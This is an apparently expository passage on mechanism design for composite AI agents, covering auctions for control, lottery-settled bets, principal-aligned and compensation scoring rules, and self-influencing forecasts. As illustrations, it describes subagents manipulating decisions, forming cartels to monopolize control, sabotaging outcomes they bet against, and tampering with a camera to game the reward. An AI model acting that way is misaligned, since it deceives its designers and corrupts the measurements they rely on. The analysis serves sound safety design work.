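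Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a forecast became public, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. A forecaster rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would do best by predicting 10.5, because publishing that forecast would raise the profit to 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict 6. Its error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for public ones, because it was predicting what would happen if nobody read them.

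The design has several requirements that carry over to subagents:

- **A real test.** Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tries the treatment when the answer is hidden. A composite agent would likewise have to try the action without having seen the forecasts.
- **No second opinion.** If people respond to a hidden answer by asking another oracle the same question, the first oracle will predict what happens after they read the second one's answer. A composite agent must therefore hide all its subagents' forecasts on a question together.
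- **No other influence.** An oracle affects the world only through its answers, but a subagent can also use its weight. Hiding A's forecasts about dinner wouldn't help if A still chose what to cook.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that hides answers only inside the system's own planning model, so people can always get a real one. The forecasts then depend on how well that model represents a world where nobody reads them.

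### The market for influence when few bets count

Under a stricter design, suggested by the last requirement, the agent could settle bets only when a lottery has chosen the action, and refund them otherwise. Subagents then couldn't affect which bets count. Their bets also couldn't draw on what the agent's own choice reveals. Without the lottery, bettors might expect a country that builds a wasteful monument to be prosperous, because only a prosperous country would build one.

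Without larger payments for rare tests, however, this design makes manipulation cheap. Suppose a government uses such a market to decide which of two companies gets a contract. In 1% of cases it flips a coin between them and settles the bets on the winner. In the other 99% it refunds every bet, and officials give the contract to the company with the higher price 80% of the time. A company that keeps its own price higher by betting on itself wins the contract this way in 0.99 × 0.8 = 79% of cases. If the bets are worthless when they count, it loses its stake only when the coin favors it, which happens in 0.5% of cases. If the contract is worth B and the stake is L, the company's average gain is

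0.792 × B − 0.005 × L

This is positive for any stake up to about 160 times the value of the contract. The price then mostly shows which company has more money to commit.

Other traders have little reason to correct the price. Suppose a share costs 0.6 and an honest trader knows it is worth 0.7. Buying it gains the trader 0.1 on average if the bet counts, but the bet counts only once in 200 times, so the overall average gain is 0.0005. If the market holds the money for a year, that 0.6 could have earned 0.024 in a savings account at 4%, which is 48 times as much.

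One response is to let everyone bet without paying in advance and bill them if the bets count. Honest traders would then have no money tied up, but neither would the manipulator, and a trader who couldn't pay the bill would have risked nothing.

A better response is lottery collateral. A provider sells claims that pay 1 only if the lottery settles a particular bet, which happens 0.5% of the time, so a fair price is about 0.005. Traders use these claims instead of cash to guarantee their bets. For 0.6, the honest trader can buy enough claims to back 200 of the underpriced shares. Its average profit is 0.1, or 17% of what it spent, although it will usually lose all 0.6. Wang and Pfeiffer's shares have much the same effect, because they pay more when the tested action was unlikely.

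The draw is random, so the provider doesn't have to worry that buyers know more than it does. It can also arrange the draws so that claims on different markets rarely pay out together, which reduces the reserves it needs. The manipulator can buy the same claims, so manipulation doesn't become more expensive in itself, but honest traders can now afford to bet against the manipulator and expect to profit.

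The calculation is less alarming for a composite agent whose subagents care only about weight. The company could afford large losses because the contract was worth something outside the market. But if the agent awards weight only when a lottery has chosen the action, these subagents gain nothing by winning control of the other decisions. The danger comes from subagents that care which action the agent takes, like the one that disliked steam.

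Such an agent could also provide lottery collateral without an outside provider. It could collect the bets on 200 decisions, then draw one decision, choose its action at random and settle only the bets on it. Each subagent could back its bets on all 200 decisions with the same weight, so its rivals would have enough weight to challenge every false forecast. The agent would have to keep the draw secret until the subagents had placed all their bets, since they could otherwise lie without risk about the other 199. The scheme therefore works better for an agent that makes many decisions at once than for one that makes them one at a time.

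## Making subagents pay for the control they use

A composite agent needs random tests because it pays subagents for forecasts about actions it may never take. It could instead sell them control. A subagent that wanted to use steam on the next stain would buy the right to decide and keep whatever reward followed. It wouldn't have to forecast anything about the brush, so the agent would never have to settle a bet on an action it didn't take.

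In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) design an agent that works this way. It has limited computing power and learns from a long series of decisions, each earning a reward between 0 and 1. Its subagents compete in an auction before every decision.

### One round of the auction

1. Each subagent recommends an action and promises a reward for it.
2. Each subagent bids its promise or its whole wealth, whichever is lower.
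3. The highest bidder wins. The agent takes the action that the winner recommended and adopts the winning bid as its own estimate of the reward.
4. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. The losers pay nothing and receive nothing.
5. Every subagent gets a small allowance, which shrinks over time.

Wealth here is an amount of money rather than a share, so the subagents' wealth doesn't have to add up to 1. Nobody receives the winner's payment.

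Suppose subagent A has a wealth of 2 and promises 0.9 for an action that is really worth 0.5. Subagent B truthfully promises 0.7 for another action and has enough wealth to back its promise. The table leaves out allowances.

| Round | A's wealth before | A's bid | B's bid | Winner | A's wealth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | A | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | A | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | A | 0.8 |
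| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | A | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | B | 0.5 |

A controls four rounds and then can't afford to outbid B. Over those rounds, the agent loses 0.8 in reward and A loses 1.5. If A had bid 0.71 each time, it could have controlled seven rounds, and the agent would have lost 1.4. But A always loses more than the agent does, because it must bid more than 0.7 to beat B and therefore loses more than 0.2 in each round it controls, while the agent loses 0.2.

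The same arithmetic limits a subagent that helps in some rounds and does harm in others. If B always bids what its own action is worth and has enough wealth to do so, A's profit in any round is at most the amount by which A improved on B. Since A's wealth can't fall below zero, the total harm A does can exceed the total good by at most its starting wealth plus its allowances. With refunded bets, by contrast, a subagent could do the same harm at every decision and never lose any weight.

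Selling control also makes the steering described earlier unprofitable. A subagent that secretly tosses a coin to choose between rice and pasta gains nothing by predicting the result, because the agent pays for a good dinner, not a correct forecast. A subagent that buys control of a repair and does it badly loses the amount it bid.

### Why the trader can't hold on to the 5

In the 5-and-10 problem, a rich trader held down the price of the 10, which kept the agent from taking it. The auction has no such price. Any subagent can recommend taking the 10 and promise a reward of 1, and the trader can stop it only by outbidding it. If a subagent recommending the 10 has 0.8 in wealth, the trader must bid more than 0.8 for the right to take the 5, which is worth 0.5, so it loses more than 0.3 every time.

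The case is harder when the rival is poor. As long as the rival has less than 0.5, the trader can truthfully promise 0.5 for the 5, win, and get its money back. The agent pays allowances so that this doesn't go on forever. Once the rival has saved 0.51, it can pay that to win one round and take the 10. It receives 1, which is enough to back its full promise in the next round, and no bid can be higher than that.

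The wait can be very long. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example of a suitable allowance, in which the subagent at position i on the agent's list receives 1 ÷ (n × i²) in round n.

| Position of the rival on the list | Rounds until its allowances exceed 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 51 |
| 4 | 1,674 |
| 5 | about 151,000 |
| 6 | about 37 million |

This allowance suits an agent with an endless list of subagents because the total paid out in each round stays finite. A designer with only ten subagents can give larger allowances. If each subagent receives 0.05 ÷ √n in round n, each can afford a bid of 0.5 after 33 rounds. But subagents can also spend their allowances on false promises. The ten allowances together average about 0.01 per round over the first 10,000 rounds, and overpromising could waste up to that much.

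### What the agent is guaranteed

Oesterheld and colleagues define rationality by two criteria, and the auction is one way to meet them.

The agent may underestimate its rewards but must not overestimate them on average. If e is its estimate in a round and r is the reward, the average of e − r must not stay above zero in the long run.

The agent must also cover every hypothesis. If a subagent keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by taking the actions it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the subagent only if the rewards on those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

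The auction's accounting ensures both. Money enters only as rewards and allowances, and no subagent that has ever had money can fall into debt. Total winning bids therefore can't exceed total rewards by more than the total allowances, and the average allowance per round shrinks to zero. A subagent that promises more than the winning bid but still loses must be short of money. Since its total allowance grows without limit, it must have spent that money on promises it didn't keep.

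Several results follow for any agent that meets the criteria:

- If some available action reliably pays at least a certain amount, and a subagent can identify that action, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least that amount. This covers the 10.
- The same holds for an action with random rewards and a known average. It also holds for rewards that only look random to anyone with the agent's computing power. An agent that can bet on remote binary digits of π or take a sure 0.6 will learn to take the 0.6.
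- Two such agents playing a game can settle on any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure by itself. They can therefore cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, though nothing ensures that they will.

The agent needs a little more computing time than its subagents, because a subagent that could work out the agent's choice in advance might always recommend a different action and promise 1 for it. The agent would then never test that subagent, even though it always promised more than the agent's estimate.

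None of this requires random choices. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can nearly always randomize, but they don't think rationality should depend on it. They also show that judging an agent by regret, meaning how much more reward other actions would have given, can lead it to earn less. In their example, action X gives a reward of 0.25 plus half the probability that the agent would choose X. Action Y gives the same reward as X plus another quarter of that probability. Y always looks at least as good, so an agent that minimizes regret settles on Y and earns 0.25. An agent that always chose X would earn 0.75. Under the auction, a subagent can promise 0.75 for X and keep its promise every time, so the agent learns to choose X. The market for backing actions copies EXP3, an algorithm designed to keep regret low.

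If the agent simply gave more control to subagents whose advice had earned high rewards, a subagent could do well just by being tested on easy decisions. Suppose the agent is offered a few numbers each day and receives the one it picks. One subagent always picks the highest. Another picks the lowest number above 0.5, or the highest if none is above 0.5. If the agent happens to try the first subagent mainly on days when all the numbers are low, the second will have the higher average, though its rule is worse. With promises, the agent instead compares each subagent's reward with what it promised that day. The first subagent can promise exactly the highest number on offer and never fall short.

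### Selling control on to the next subagent

The idea of an auction for control dates from the 1980s. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) recounts how, in John Holland's "bucket brigade", simple rules, each with a condition and an action, bid for the right to post messages on a shared board. Winners paid their bids to the winners of the previous step, so a reward at the end of a chain of actions gradually reached the rules that had made it possible. Jürgen Schmidhuber let the rules set their own bids and required that their trades conserve money. Eric Baum's Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, added strict property rights. One subagent at a time owns the right to act, collects any reward from its action, and then sells the right to the highest bidder.

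Suppose one subagent clears the kitchen counter, which earns nothing, and another then cooks a dinner worth 1. The cook can pay up to 1 for control of a kitchen with a clear counter. If the cook pays the first subagent 0.8, that subagent can afford to pay 0.7 for its own turn. A subagent that leaves a mess will get a lower price. Conserving money matters because a group of subagents could otherwise grow rich by trading with each other without earning any reward.

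According to Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, the price subagents pay for control comes to estimate the future reward from using a given subagent, determines which subagent acts next (the one with the highest estimate), and keeps out newcomers that aren't better than their direct competitors. In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, Baum and Durdanovic (2000) started with programs made of random code and let them trade. The economy learned to solve almost all of a set of random block-stacking problems with goal stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods managed stacks of at most 8. Baum and Durdanovic also report that it learned to unscramble about half of a scrambled Rubik's cube.

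These results were impressive for the time, but nothing guaranteed that the systems would keep testing alternatives. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* gave a Hayek machine a one-bit memory, which it used to solve a small navigation task. The solution was nearly optimal but included one unnecessary subagent. Once a way of acting seemed to work well, the machine stuck to it.

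Paying the previous owner also creates a weakness that the auction of Oesterheld and colleagues doesn't have. A subagent that already owns control and wins the next auction pays itself. Suppose A owns control, starts with a wealth of 2 and bids everything it has each round. Each time, it gets the whole bid back and collects 0.5 for its poor action, so its wealth keeps growing. B could earn the agent 0.7 a round, but it can't buy control unless it has more wealth than A.

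To prevent such holdouts, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest charging the owner a small, fixed fraction of its wealth as rent. At 5% a round, A's wealth would level off at about 10 instead of growing forever. That helps only if some rival can raise more than 10. When the payment leaves the market, as it does in the design of Oesterheld and colleagues, the winner has to buy control again every round.

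### Second-price auctions and free threats

A subagent that must pay its own bid if it wins has a reason to promise less than it expects its action to earn. If A's action is worth 0.7 and A thinks nobody else will bid more than 0.5, A earns most by promising 0.51. If a rival bids 0.6 instead, the agent takes an action worth at most 0.6, although A's action could have earned the agent 0.7.

The usual solution is a second-price (Vickrey) auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding below the true value can't lower the price a winner pays, but it can lose the auction. In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) use this auction among subagents that buy control at one step and sell it at the next. They prove that the agent acts optimally if every subagent bids the true long-run value of its action, and that no subagent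 can gain by bidding differently while the others keep bidding this way.

But worse outcomes can be stable too. Suppose one subagent's action is worth 1 and another's is worth 2, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins and gains 1, and it pays nothing for blocking the better action. The second could win only by bidding more than 100, and would then have to pay 100 for something worth 2. So the agent keeps taking the worse action.

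The threat costs the winner nothing only because the rival no longer bids 2. If the rival still bid 2, the winner would pay 2 for something worth 1 and soon run out of money. But a rival that keeps losing earns the same whether it bids 2 or 0, so a learning subagent has no incentive to keep bidding honestly. Oesterheld and colleagues mention that their construction would also work with a second-price auction. A designer who switches to one should at least keep the cap on bids, and should probably include some subagents that always bid what they expect to earn.

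Chang and colleagues solve the problem by assigning each action to two cloned subagents, which bid against each other. Since both can earn the same from the action, they drive its price up to its true value. Price bubbles can arise because the seller receives the highest bid while the buyer pays only the second-highest. Clones also prevent these bubbles, because the two bids should then be equal.

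Chang and colleagues tested this with subagents that used neural networks to learn their bids. In one task, the agent chose among four actions worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Cloned subagents in a second-price auction learned to bid closest to the true values, and the agent made the best choices. In another task, the agent had to move right along a chain of states to reach a reward of 0.8 at the end. Without clones, the agent never found the best way of acting. When subagents paid what they bid, for example, the bids fell to almost nothing. When sellers received more than buyers paid, the subagent for moving left outbid the one for moving right, even with clones. The version that worked best used clones and gave the seller exactly what the buyer paid.

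These subagents all pursued their own profit. Two clones that both wanted to block an action could agree that only one would bid high, which would make the threat free again.

### An economy of language models

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) revived the Hayek machine with language models. All the subagents run on the same model and differ only in their written instructions, which specify when to act and what to do. The highest bidder among those ready to act takes a turn and pays the subagent that acted before it. Subagents also pay rent, and new ones replace any whose wealth falls below zero. The new subagents' instructions are adapted from those of rich subagents or corrected from those of failed ones.

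Each subagent's bid is set for it when it is first ready to act, slightly above the highest competing bid, and never changes after that. This guarantees the newcomer one trial. Qi and colleagues also tried bids written by the model and bids proportional to wealth, but fixed bids worked best. They consider this consistent with Baum's earlier finding that adjustable bids can cause speculative bubbles. Fixed bids prevent a subagent from making threats or strategically lowering its bid, but they also prevent it from bidding more for a decision it understands unusually well.

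On a set of mathematics problems, the best run raised the accuracy of a group of restricted subagents from 15.9% to 57.0%. The average run reached 43.9%, below the 51.9% that the same model scored working alone without the restrictions. On financial research questions, the full system averaged 52.5%, compared with 48.0% without auctions and 26.0% without the replacements modeled on failed subagents. Trying out new subagents therefore seems to have mattered much more than auctioning control.

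Qi and colleagues also checked whether a generalist with access to every tool would take over the financial task. It multiplied for a while, then shrank back to a single copy while the specialists spread. This is some evidence that a subagent won't monopolize a task by having broader abilities, but the experiment didn't test whether one could do so by steering the actions it bets on.

In their theory, a malicious subagent acting alone will go bankrupt if it bids more than its actions bring in. But payments within a group cancel out, so a cartel survives if its members together don't lose money to outsiders, and it may even become a monopoly. For example, two subagents that take turns could each pay the other 0.9 for control of actions worth 0.5. Neither would lose anything overall, and an honest rival that could afford only 0.7 would never get a turn. In the auction of Oesterheld and colleagues,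 the same pair would lose 0.4 every round.

### Why good payments resemble shares

An agent could also pay a subagent for advice without selling it control. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends an action and predicts its result. The decision maker always follows the recommendation and pays the expert based on the prediction and the result. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask which payment rules make recommending the best action and predicting honestly the expert's best strategy.

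The decision maker's payments to the expert must amount to giving or selling it shares in the result. A share pays 1 for each unit of reward the decision maker receives. An expert that holds shares wants them to be worth as much as possible, so it recommends the best action. If the price rises with each share the expert buys, the expert stops buying when the price reaches what it thinks a share is worth, which reveals the reward it expects.

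A simple version lets the expert report an expected reward m and buy m shares, at a price that rises steadily from 0 to m. The shares cost m² ÷ 2 in total. If the actual reward is y, the payment is

m × y − m² ÷ 2

| True value of the recommended action | Reported value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.245 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.045 |

The expert earns most by recommending the better action and honestly reporting that action's value. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, doubling this payment gives the asymmetric rule that made a single expert honest about which action was better.

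The expert stays honest only if the decision maker doesn't pay it for predicting anything else about the result. Such a payment would again tempt the expert to recommend whichever action had the most predictable result. A household robot can therefore pay subagents to predict how well steam will work on a stain on average, but not also how often steam will shrink the carpet, unless shrinkage matters only through its effect on the reward.

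Oesterheld and Conitzer find that a scheme with several experts can work whatever information they have only if none of them can profit from failure. In market terms, the experts must not be able to sell shares short. Bets between subagents break this rule, because a subagent that bets a loaf will turn out badly gains weight when it does. In the auction for control, the winner in effect buys one share at its own bid and the losers hold nothing, so no subagent receives money for a failure. A losing subagent may still benefit from a rival's failure, because a poorer rival is easier to outbid next time.

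The second consequence is a problem for an agent that wants to learn which subagents to trust. Such a scheme can't pay experts according to how much they improve the forecast, and it pays even an expert whose information turns out to be useless. If all the subagents held equal shares, they would all gain equally and their relative influence would never change. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest giving more shares to experts whose information the decision maker would have paid more for beforehand, but the designer would then need to know in advance which experts are likely to be useful.

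A subagent's shares also have to outweigh its other interests. If steam would raise the expected reward by 0.1 and A's dislike of steam is equivalent to a loss of 0.05, A will recommend steam only if it holds more than half a share. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules that get experts to report their true beliefs even when they care about the decision itself. Such rules would be hard to apply to a subagent whose interests nobody has identified.

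Sometimes the agent can learn how good a recommendation was without following it. If a subagent advises taking an umbrella, the agent will see whether it rains even if it leaves the umbrella at home. *Beyond Self-Resolution* shows that the agent can then pay the subagent according to the recommendation's value, which makes honest advice a best response. This method fails when the agent follows the advice and sees only the result of the action it took.

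### What the price leaves out

The auction of Oesterheld and colleagues charges a winner for the reward the agent could have had in the current round, but not for the action's effects on later rounds, which may depend on what the agent chose earlier.

Suppose subagent B can earn the agent 0.9 a day by mending clothes, and subagent A can earn it 0.6 a day by baking. A has a wealth of 1. One day A bids 0.91, wins, bakes a loaf and throws away the needle, losing 0.31 that day. After that, B can bid at most 0.3, so A wins every auction by bidding 0.31 and profits 0.29 a day. A recovers its loss in two days, but the agent earns 0.3 a day less than it would have from mending until someone buys a needle.

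This doesn't violate either criterion, because the agent's estimates aren't too high and it isn't rejecting any subagent that could keep a higher promise. The limit on how much harm A could do relied on comparing A with what B could earn in each round, and A has lowered what B could earn. The Hayek machine would charge A for some of the damage only if A ever sold control of the home, since control would sell for less without a needle. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that auctions in which subagents bid on combinations of decisions could optimize across them, but they don't develop such a design.

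Dangerous actions are another difficulty because the agent has to keep testing any subagent that promises more than its estimate, including one that promises a reward of 1 for leaving the stove unattended. Suppose the reward is always 0, honest rivals bid 0.7, and each subagent receives the more generous allowance of 0.05 ÷ √n. The subagent then has enough for about 14 tests in the first 10,000 decisions, and the tests continue indefinitely, though they become rarer.

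The designer can't solve this just by making a fire count for much more than a stain in the rewards. Suppose a fire earns 0, a stain that stays earns 0.9999 and a clean carpet earns 1. If steam works 10 percentage points more often than the brush, its expected reward is only 0.00001 higher. A subagent with a wealth of 2 could then block steam on about 100,000 stains before its wealth fell to 1. As with random choice, it is safer to remove dangerous actions from the list before the subagents bid.

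Finally, the winner receives whatever reward the agent records. If the robot judges its cleaning by a camera, a subagent can promise a reward of 1, cover the lens with a picture of a clean carpet, and keep its promise every time. Honest subagents that sometimes fail to remove a stain can't match that record. The guarantee about reliable actions then harms the designer, because it implies that the agent's average recorded reward must approach 1, and covering the lens may be the only way to achieve that. Selling control therefore makes sense only if the subagents can't tamper with the measurement used to pay them.

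## Limiting what a subagent can earn by causing an event

An agent that needs forecasts as well as decisions may have to let its subagents bet on results they can influence. The designer can then try to set the payments so that a subagent gains nothing by doing harm.

### Why rare events pay the most

In an ordinary betting market, a share in an event with a price of p pays 1 if the event happens. Someone who can make the event happen gets back 1 ÷ p for every unit staked. At a price of 0.05, this is 20 times the stake, a profit of 1,900%. Someone who can prevent the event and bets against it pays 0.95 to receive 1, a profit of 5.3%. If the event is an assassination, a would-be assassin can therefore earn far more than a bodyguard with the same amount of money.

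The entropy-market problem is that a market's largest payouts go to bets on the least expected events, and it is easier to surprise people by wrecking something than by building it. A composite agent has the same problem when it gives weight to subagents that cause events only they expect.

One remedy is to make bettors lock up extra money. Anyone who buys a share at a price p below one half also puts down a reserve of 1 − 2p, which they get back whatever happens. At a price of 0.05, the reserve is 0.90 and the total stake is 0.95. The bettor receives 1.90 if the event happens and 0.90 if it doesn't, so forcing the event earns a 100% return. The return is the same at every price below one half, because the total stake is 1 − p and the bettor receives twice that if the event happens.

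When a share costs more than 0.50, the reserve is negative, which makes it a loan. In the example, someone betting against the event borrows 0.90 of the 0.95 the share costs and puts down the other 0.05. They owe 0.90 if the event happens and receive 0.10 if it doesn't, so the bodyguard's profit is now 100% too.

| Price of the event | Ordinary profit from causing it | Ordinary profit from preventing it | Profit from either, with reserves and loans |
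|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9,900% | 1% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 1,900% | 5.3% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 400% | 25% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The reserve also reduces the reward for honest forecasts of surprises. A subagent that correctly gives the event a 20% chance when the price is 0.05 expects a profit of 300% in the ordinary market, but only 16% with the reserve.

Lenders can also undo the reserve. Since the bettor is certain to get the reserve back, a lender can safely advance the 0.90 for a small fee. The bettor then risks only 0.05 of its own money and again earns nearly 1,900% by forcing the event. The designer of a composite agent can at least forbid subagents to lend each other weight.

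Even without lenders, the reserve only slows a takeover. A subagent that is certain to bring about an event can safely stake all its weight. If its rivals keep accepting its bets, it doubles its weight each time and goes from 1% to 64% in six events. In the ordinary market, at a steady price of 0.05, the same subagent could take all the weight in two events.

The reserve treats all events alike, although some are harder to cause than others and some do no harm. A designer who knows which events are harmful could lower the profit on just those.

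### Paying more when things go well

In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) study payments that depend on what the principal (whoever pays for the forecasts) wants. They point out that a market on whether a terrorist attack will happen may encourage terrorism, and that a company's internal market on whether a product will be released may encourage sabotage. They call a payment scheme principal-aligned if it gives forecasters no incentive to take actions that are bad for the principal.

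If the only outcomes are success and failure, the condition is that a subagent must earn at least as much from success as from failure, whatever it has forecast. The logarithmic score breaks this condition. A subagent that gives a repair a 10% chance of working scores −2.3 if the repair works and −0.1 if it fails, so it gains 2.2 by botching the repair.

The asymmetric rule that made a single expert honest about which developer to hire meets the condition, because a subagent that gives success a probability of p always earns 2p more from a success than from a failure.

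| Forecast of success | Gain from success over failure, logarithmic score | Gain from success over failure, asymmetric rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Under the asymmetric rule, a pessimist has little incentive to help the repair along but no incentive to spoil it.

The condition is stricter when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose a burnt loaf and an underbaked one are equally bad for the agent, but a subagent earns more when the loaf is burnt. The subagent could then profit by burning loaves that would have been underbaked, even if it occasionally ruined a good one. To rule this out completely, the payments must again amount to shares in the outcome's value, like the payments that make an expert recommend the best action. The agent then can't reward a subagent for knowing how a loaf will go wrong, and the designer must be able to say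 how good each outcome is. Shi and colleagues also consider principals with uncertain preferences and forecasters who can take only certain actions, which allows a wider range of payment schemes.

Principal-aligned payments become expensive with many forecasters. Hanson's market scoring rule pays only for changes to the forecast. Under it, a subagent that lowers the forecast from 0.8 to 0.6 loses 0.12 if the repair works and gains 0.28 if it fails, even with the asymmetric rule, so it would profit from sabotaging the repair. The principal could remove this incentive by paying every forecaster its full score, but a hundred forecasters could then cost up to 100, while a market that starts at 0.5 costs at most 0.25 however many take part. Shi and colleagues prove that a principal can't avoid this kind of expense, because in the worst case a principal-aligned scheme for n forecasters costs roughly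 n times as much as a scheme without the guarantee.

A composite agent that rewards its subagents with weight can't learn from the result if its scheme is principal-aligned. Such a scheme must leave every subagent with at least as much weight after a success as after a failure. But the weights add up to 1 in both cases, so no subagent can have more after a success unless another has less. Every subagent's weight must therefore be the same either way.

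The designer could instead pay subagents in something whose total can grow, like the wealth in the auction for control. This works only if subagents care about how much they have. If they care about having more than their rivals, a subagent still gains by causing a failure that makes its rivals lose more than it does.

### Subagents that care what the agent decides

So far, the subagents have cared only about their payments. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* deals with an expert who also has a stake in the decision. In its example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park, or in a banquet hall if rain is likely. The mayor consults a weather forecaster who is related to the hall's owner.

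Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast chance of rain is at least 40%, and the forecaster gains 0.1 from the rental. The mayor pays the forecaster by a quadratic score, which lowers the average payment by e² when the reported probability is off by e. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% loses 0.01 by reporting 40% but gains 0.1 from the rental. The forecaster profits from lying whenever they believe the chance is between about 8% and 40%.

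The solution is what the paper calls a compensation rule:

payment = proper score − expert's own benefit from the decision taken

The mayor deducts 0.1 whenever the ceremony is in the hall. The forecaster's total gain is then just the proper score, so honesty is best again. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal has this form, though the designer can choose any proper score.

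The mayor must know how much each decision is worth to the forecaster and whether that value depends on the weather. The forecaster doesn't need to know the 40% threshold, but must be able to check the decision afterward.

A rough estimate of the forecaster's interests may be enough. If the mayor knows each benefit to within a range of width δ and always deducts the midpoint, lying gains the forecaster at most δ. With the quadratic score, the forecaster would never misreport by more than √δ, which is 10 percentage points if δ is 0.01. Such a lie can change the decision only when the true chance of rain is within 10 points of the threshold, where the two venues are about equally good for the mayor. The mayor can reduce the damage further by penalizing errors more heavily near the threshold.

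An outside expert might refuse to take part if the deduction is too large, so the mayor may have to pay extra. A composite agent can avoid the extra payment by requiring its subagents to forecast. If there are several experts, and each receives the compensation payment and pays the previous expert's, an expert who expects a later report to change the decision may lie to raise its own payment. Other versions avoid this, but they seem to need a subsidy proportional to the number of experts, even when all the experts want the same thing.

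The rule also depends on two facts about rain. The mayor finds out whether it rained no matter where the ceremony was held, and the forecaster can't make it rain. But if the household robot uses the brush, it doesn't learn how steam would have worked. A subagent may also be able to botch the cleaning.

The designer also has to find out what the subagents want. If subagent A dislikes steam and the robot compensates it with 0.05 each time steam is used, A has an incentive to claim a dislike of 0.5 to get more compensation.

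*Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (Cai, Mahdian and colleagues, 2018) shows how an auction can draw out preferences and forecasts together. A website must choose which merchant's coupon to show to a customer. Each merchant reports what being chosen is worth to it and how likely the customer is to buy. The website adds the merchant's benefit to the customer's expected benefit and picks the highest total. The winner pays the second-highest total and receives a payment for its forecast, set by a proper scoring rule. If the merchant was honest, that payment equals the customer's expected benefit on average, so the merchant's expected profit is the amount by which its total exceeds the runner-up's. It can't increase this expected profit by lying about either its own benefit or the customer's likelihood of buying.

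Suppose two subagents use this auction to choose a robot's cleaning method, and a clean carpet is worth 1 to the robot. A backs the brush, which works 70% of the time, and also values using the brush for its own sake at 0.05. B backs steam, which works 80% of the time, and has no preference between the methods. The totals are 0.75 for the brush and 0.80 for steam, so the robot uses steam. If A's preference were worth 0.15, the brush's total would be 0.85 and the robot would use it, even though it works less often. But A would have to pay 0.80 for the choice and would get back only 0.70 on average.

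The auction works only if the third party's benefit is a convex function of the forecast, meaning that its graph never bends downward. A designer therefore can't use the auction to enforce a rule such as "never choose an action with less than a 90% chance of success". A single result can't distinguish a 90% chance from one just below it. Cai and colleagues show that even an approximate version of such a rule is generally impossible if the auction must stay truthful and also take into account what winning is worth to the bidders.

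### Forecasts that move their own results

A subagent can also influence an event just by forecasting it. Suppose the robot tells its owner how likely dinner is to be ready on time, and the owner helps more when the forecast is higher. If the forecast is 0.7, the chance is exactly 0.7. Each extra point in the forecast raises the true chance by a fraction α of a point:

true chance = 0.7 + α × (forecast − 0.7)

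The only honest forecast is 0.7, because no other forecast is correct once the owner has heard it. The table shows which forecast earns the highest expected quadratic score.

| Influence α | Best-scoring forecast | True chance after that forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.7025 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.725 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

A forecaster expects a higher score when the event is more certain, so it exaggerates its forecast to make dinner more certain to be on time. The gain from a small exaggeration is proportional to its size, while the penalty for inaccuracy grows with its square, so in this example a small enough exaggeration always raises the expected score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that, for any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule and under mild assumptions about how forecasts affect results, the report with the highest expected score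 is almost never exactly honest unless it treats some outcome as certain or impossible.

They also prove limits on the error. With the quadratic score and two outcomes, the gap between the forecast and the true chance is at most α times the forecast's distance from one half. In the table, α is 0.25 and the forecast is 0.3 from one half, so the limit is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, which is exactly the gap shown. The forecast can differ from the honest forecast by more than this limit, and here it differs by 0.10.

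Every forecast is within 0.5 of one half, so the error is at most α/2. For example, if the agent's combined forecast has an influence of 0.5 and a subagent supplies 20% of it, the subagent's own influence α is 0.1, and its forecast can be wrong by at most 5 percentage points.

In practice, errors may be fairly large. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five outcomes, using 948 randomly generated patterns for how a forecast influences the outcome. Treating each set of five probabilities as a point in space, the average distance between the forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. The patterns were artificial, so the simulation gives little evidence of how much influence real forecasts have.

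With two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes, but only by making accuracy much more important for some forecasts than for others. At α = 0.25, a rule that keeps the error below one percentage point has stakes about 8 times as high near a probability of two thirds as near one half. For an error below a tenth of a point, the ratio is about a billion. Every scoring rule with such a guarantee provably has stakes that become exponentially uneven as the allowed error shrinks. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small if the designer knows only a limit on the forecaster's influence.

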